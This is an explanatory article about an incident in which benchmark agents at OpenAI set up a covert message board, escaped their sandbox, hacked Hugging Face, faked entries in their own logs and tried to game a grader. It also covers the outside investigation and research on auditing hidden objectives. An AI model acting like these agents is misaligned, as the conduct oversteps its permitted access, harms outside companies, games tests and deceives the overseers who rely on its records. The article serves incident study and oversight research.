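Anthropic investigated its own models and had to withdraw its first explanation. OpenAI had a much larger incident in July 2026 and let outside researchers examine many of the records. The researchers agreed with OpenAI about most of what its models had done, but explained the behaviour differently.

### What happened in July 2026

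OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of its 898 tasks, an AI agent (a model that works through a task with tools) has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards. The agents had no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact each other.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they improvised inside an internal store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

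About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither OpenAI nor the investigators have published how many agents were running on each model in total, so these shares don't show that agents running on the research model were more likely to join.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI did not know for a week. Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

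### What earlier tests and alerts had suggested

OpenAI's testing had a coverage gap. ExploitGym scores whether a model can hack, but OpenAI didn't build a test of whether a model would attack systems outside its task until after the incident. In the new test, using the instructions and software from OpenAI's products could cut such attacks more than 100-fold. The July behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what ChatGPT users would encounter, and tests of the released product might have shown little sign of it.

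OpenAI had seen other signs, though. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first message-board post to 12 May, during training. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet without permission, and around then an internal team noticed both behaviours. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights a security alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board to move through the network, and decided the test could continue.

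The agents' activity overloaded the package store on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents had set up a new board by the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response had not understood that the first board existed or why it mattered.

This is a clearer case of an overruled warning than the one before the flattery update of April 2025, because the staff who responded on 27 June had correctly identified what the agents were doing.

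OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It had not been running such monitors on these tests. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so the current system may have had an advantage that no earlier one could have had. An alert also might not have prevented the break-in, since staff received one in June and let the test go on.

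### Stealing answers or studying the grader

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions and were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was graded. The two explanations suggest different fixes. If the agents were looking for the grading rules, protecting the answers better would do little to stop them, but telling them the rules might.

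The best evidence for the second explanation is that the agents already had the answers. Within hours of the new board's first message, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and one agent confirmed that the method gave the right result. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that a grader would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained without using the specified flaw.

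Using the flaw was impossible in many of the tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved as intended, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, the agents mostly used the board to work on making a cheat look legitimate. Some tried to substitute an easier target, and others tried to alter their own records or interfere with the grader. This work led agents to search Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs, which they hoped would reveal how the grader worked.

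The agents had misunderstood the grader. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the one it had calculated, and the break-in could not have improved any score.

### How confident the investigators were

Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. The model labelled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. Most agents had both interests, so these counts do little to distinguish between the explanations.

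The model then assigned each agent a main motive. For about 60% this was understanding or reaching the grader, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or other agents' records. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully. If 15 of the roughly 60 agents in the first group belonged in the second, the two groups would be the same size. The second group could also be too large, because the researchers suspect that some agents wanted the records for reasons other than finding a solution.

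The 100 agents had also joined an attack that others had started. The search for Hugging Face passwords began with an agent that thought a restricted dataset, containing another model's attempts at a similar benchmark, might be useful. The agent that later took control of a Hugging Face server and became one of the attack's coordinators hoped to find logs of earlier attempts at its exact task. Both agents seem at least as interested in solutions as in grading. The investigators' explanation is therefore better supported for the 100 than for the agents that led the attack.

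### Where OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as the outside investigation, still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver". But it also said that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, because of their beliefs about the grader.

The accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because "solution" can mean either the flag, which only proves that an agent succeeded, or a worked solution, which would show how to get the flag through the specified flaw. A worked solution would also satisfy the grader that the agents imagined. Already having the flag is therefore strong evidence against a plan to steal flags, but not against a plan to steal worked solutions. However, many agents were convinced that their task had no solution, and a plan to steal a worked one would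 make little sense for them.

Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by restarting agents from just before they joined the attack, telling some that the grader checks only the flag and others that Hugging Face holds no solutions. If the agents were mainly trying to get past the grader, the first message should stop many more of them than the second. Anthropic used a similar method when it resampled Mythos 5.

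Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. This was a reasonable precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it left the investigators with written reasoning as their main evidence of motive. Anthropic had relied too heavily on the same kind of evidence in July. A version of the experiment is still possible, but only with GPT-5.6 Sol, which remained available and had the smaller role in the incident.

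### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice as they found gaps in the data.

| Visit | Agents' records available | State of the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 280 | Too little time and data for confident conclusions |
| 5 to 6 August | About 285 | Most of the relevant activity turned out to be missing |
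| 15 to 16 August | About 1,300 | Nearly complete; faked entries discovered |

OpenAI had chosen the first records by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in those records for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the exercise with more messages, estimated that the first records covered about 30% of the activity, and supplied a much larger set.

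With the larger set, the investigators identified the likely author of 99 messages in a sample of 100. They could have got that result by chance even if the set covered only about 95% of the messages. Many of the records were missing some of an agent's activity, so the investigators estimated that they had covered a little over 90% of all activity on the board.

On the third visit, the investigators discovered that agents had learned to fake entries in their own records, so that the record showed one command while the agent ran another. At least 96 records contained such entries, all apparently small trials. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, the investigators would have treated every record as genuine.

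Many records ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. The same model had powered some of the attackers. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying but could not rule that out. Having another developer's model repeat the classification of motives would be a cheap and useful check.

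OpenAI also limited what they could examine to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards of May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its response to the warnings. It also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, although a proposal METR had published the day before included this question.

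The explanation based on training therefore comes only from OpenAI. Its staff reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating, probing of the surrounding systems and serious unauthorised communication had all become more common. Training had sometimes rewarded this conduct. One agent, asked to recreate a hidden program, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high score. The model had also trained while the first message board was open.

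This is good evidence that the agents learned the habits in training. But OpenAI has not reported training a similar model without the rewarded cheating or without access to the shared store, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

### Practising on a model with a known secret

An investigator who names a motive in a real incident has no known answer to check it against. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a March 2025 paper by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a test case in which the answer was known. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the automated scorers that stand in for human raters during training. They first taught it about a list of supposed flaws in these scorers, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited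 others that training had never rewarded it for exploiting.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done. Three had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, prompting the model to behave in revealing ways, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret.

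The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams are too few to prove it. Even if access made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that the one team to fail was the team with the least access. The training data was also unusually helpful, because the researchers had put documents about the flaws into it.

Anthropic later gave the same problem to automated investigators in its 2025 work on auditing agents. A single AI investigator found the planted objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many investigators found it in 42%. If the single investigator's attempts were independent, ten of them would include at least one correct answer about 75% of the time, but somebody would still have to recognise it among the wrong ones. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the approach to 56 models with planted behaviours and found that how a behaviour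 had been trained into a model strongly affected how hard it was to uncover.

The classification of the 100 agents has no measured error rate. Wijk and colleagues could estimate one by running the same classifier on agents given a known reason to search a website, half to find solutions and half to find the grader's rules. If the classifier confused the two in a quarter of cases, the split of 60% to 30% would be much less reliable.

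Finding a planted objective doesn't guarantee that the same method would find a real one. Researchers usually plant a single cause, and they know there is something to find. In July, impossible tasks, very long runs, a shared store and a mistaken belief about the grader all contributed, and the correct explanation may be a combination of causes that no investigator would think to name.

### Who controls an outside inquiry

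OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues over a thousand unredacted records and let them interview nine of its researchers in some depth, far more access than most outsiders have had. METR took no fee. But OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from the removals they disclose.

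The investigators also admit that, while drafting, they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the investigation's terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted a neutral body with editorial independence and the same kind of access as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. METR's proposal is milder. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, companies would keep a systematic log of incidents, and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's work.

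The British polling companies of 2015 also handed over raw data, and the inquiry into their polls could trace the error through every stage, from the choice of respondents to the final weighting. The data came from nine competing companies, so what the inquiry could find did not depend on any single company's records. METR's investigators had raw data for one stage, the agents' actions in July, and could not examine the training before it or the decisions of the staff who let the tests continue.

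A court may look into what METR could not. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The alert of 27 June supports the claim that OpenAI could have expected agents to communicate and move through its network. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have expected them to attack another company. On 26 May, agents used exposed passwords to create pages on Hugging Face, but OpenAI has not said when its staff learned of this.

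OpenAI wrote in its summary of 26 August that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report of the same day it wrote that they "could have".

Employees' freedom to talk to investigators is also in dispute. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers reject the accusations. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

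The public evidence does not show who is right. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If employees become more cautious with METR too, the next investigators will find it harder to rely on OpenAI's researchers, as Wijk and colleagues did in August, to explain how the company selected the records and what was missing from them.
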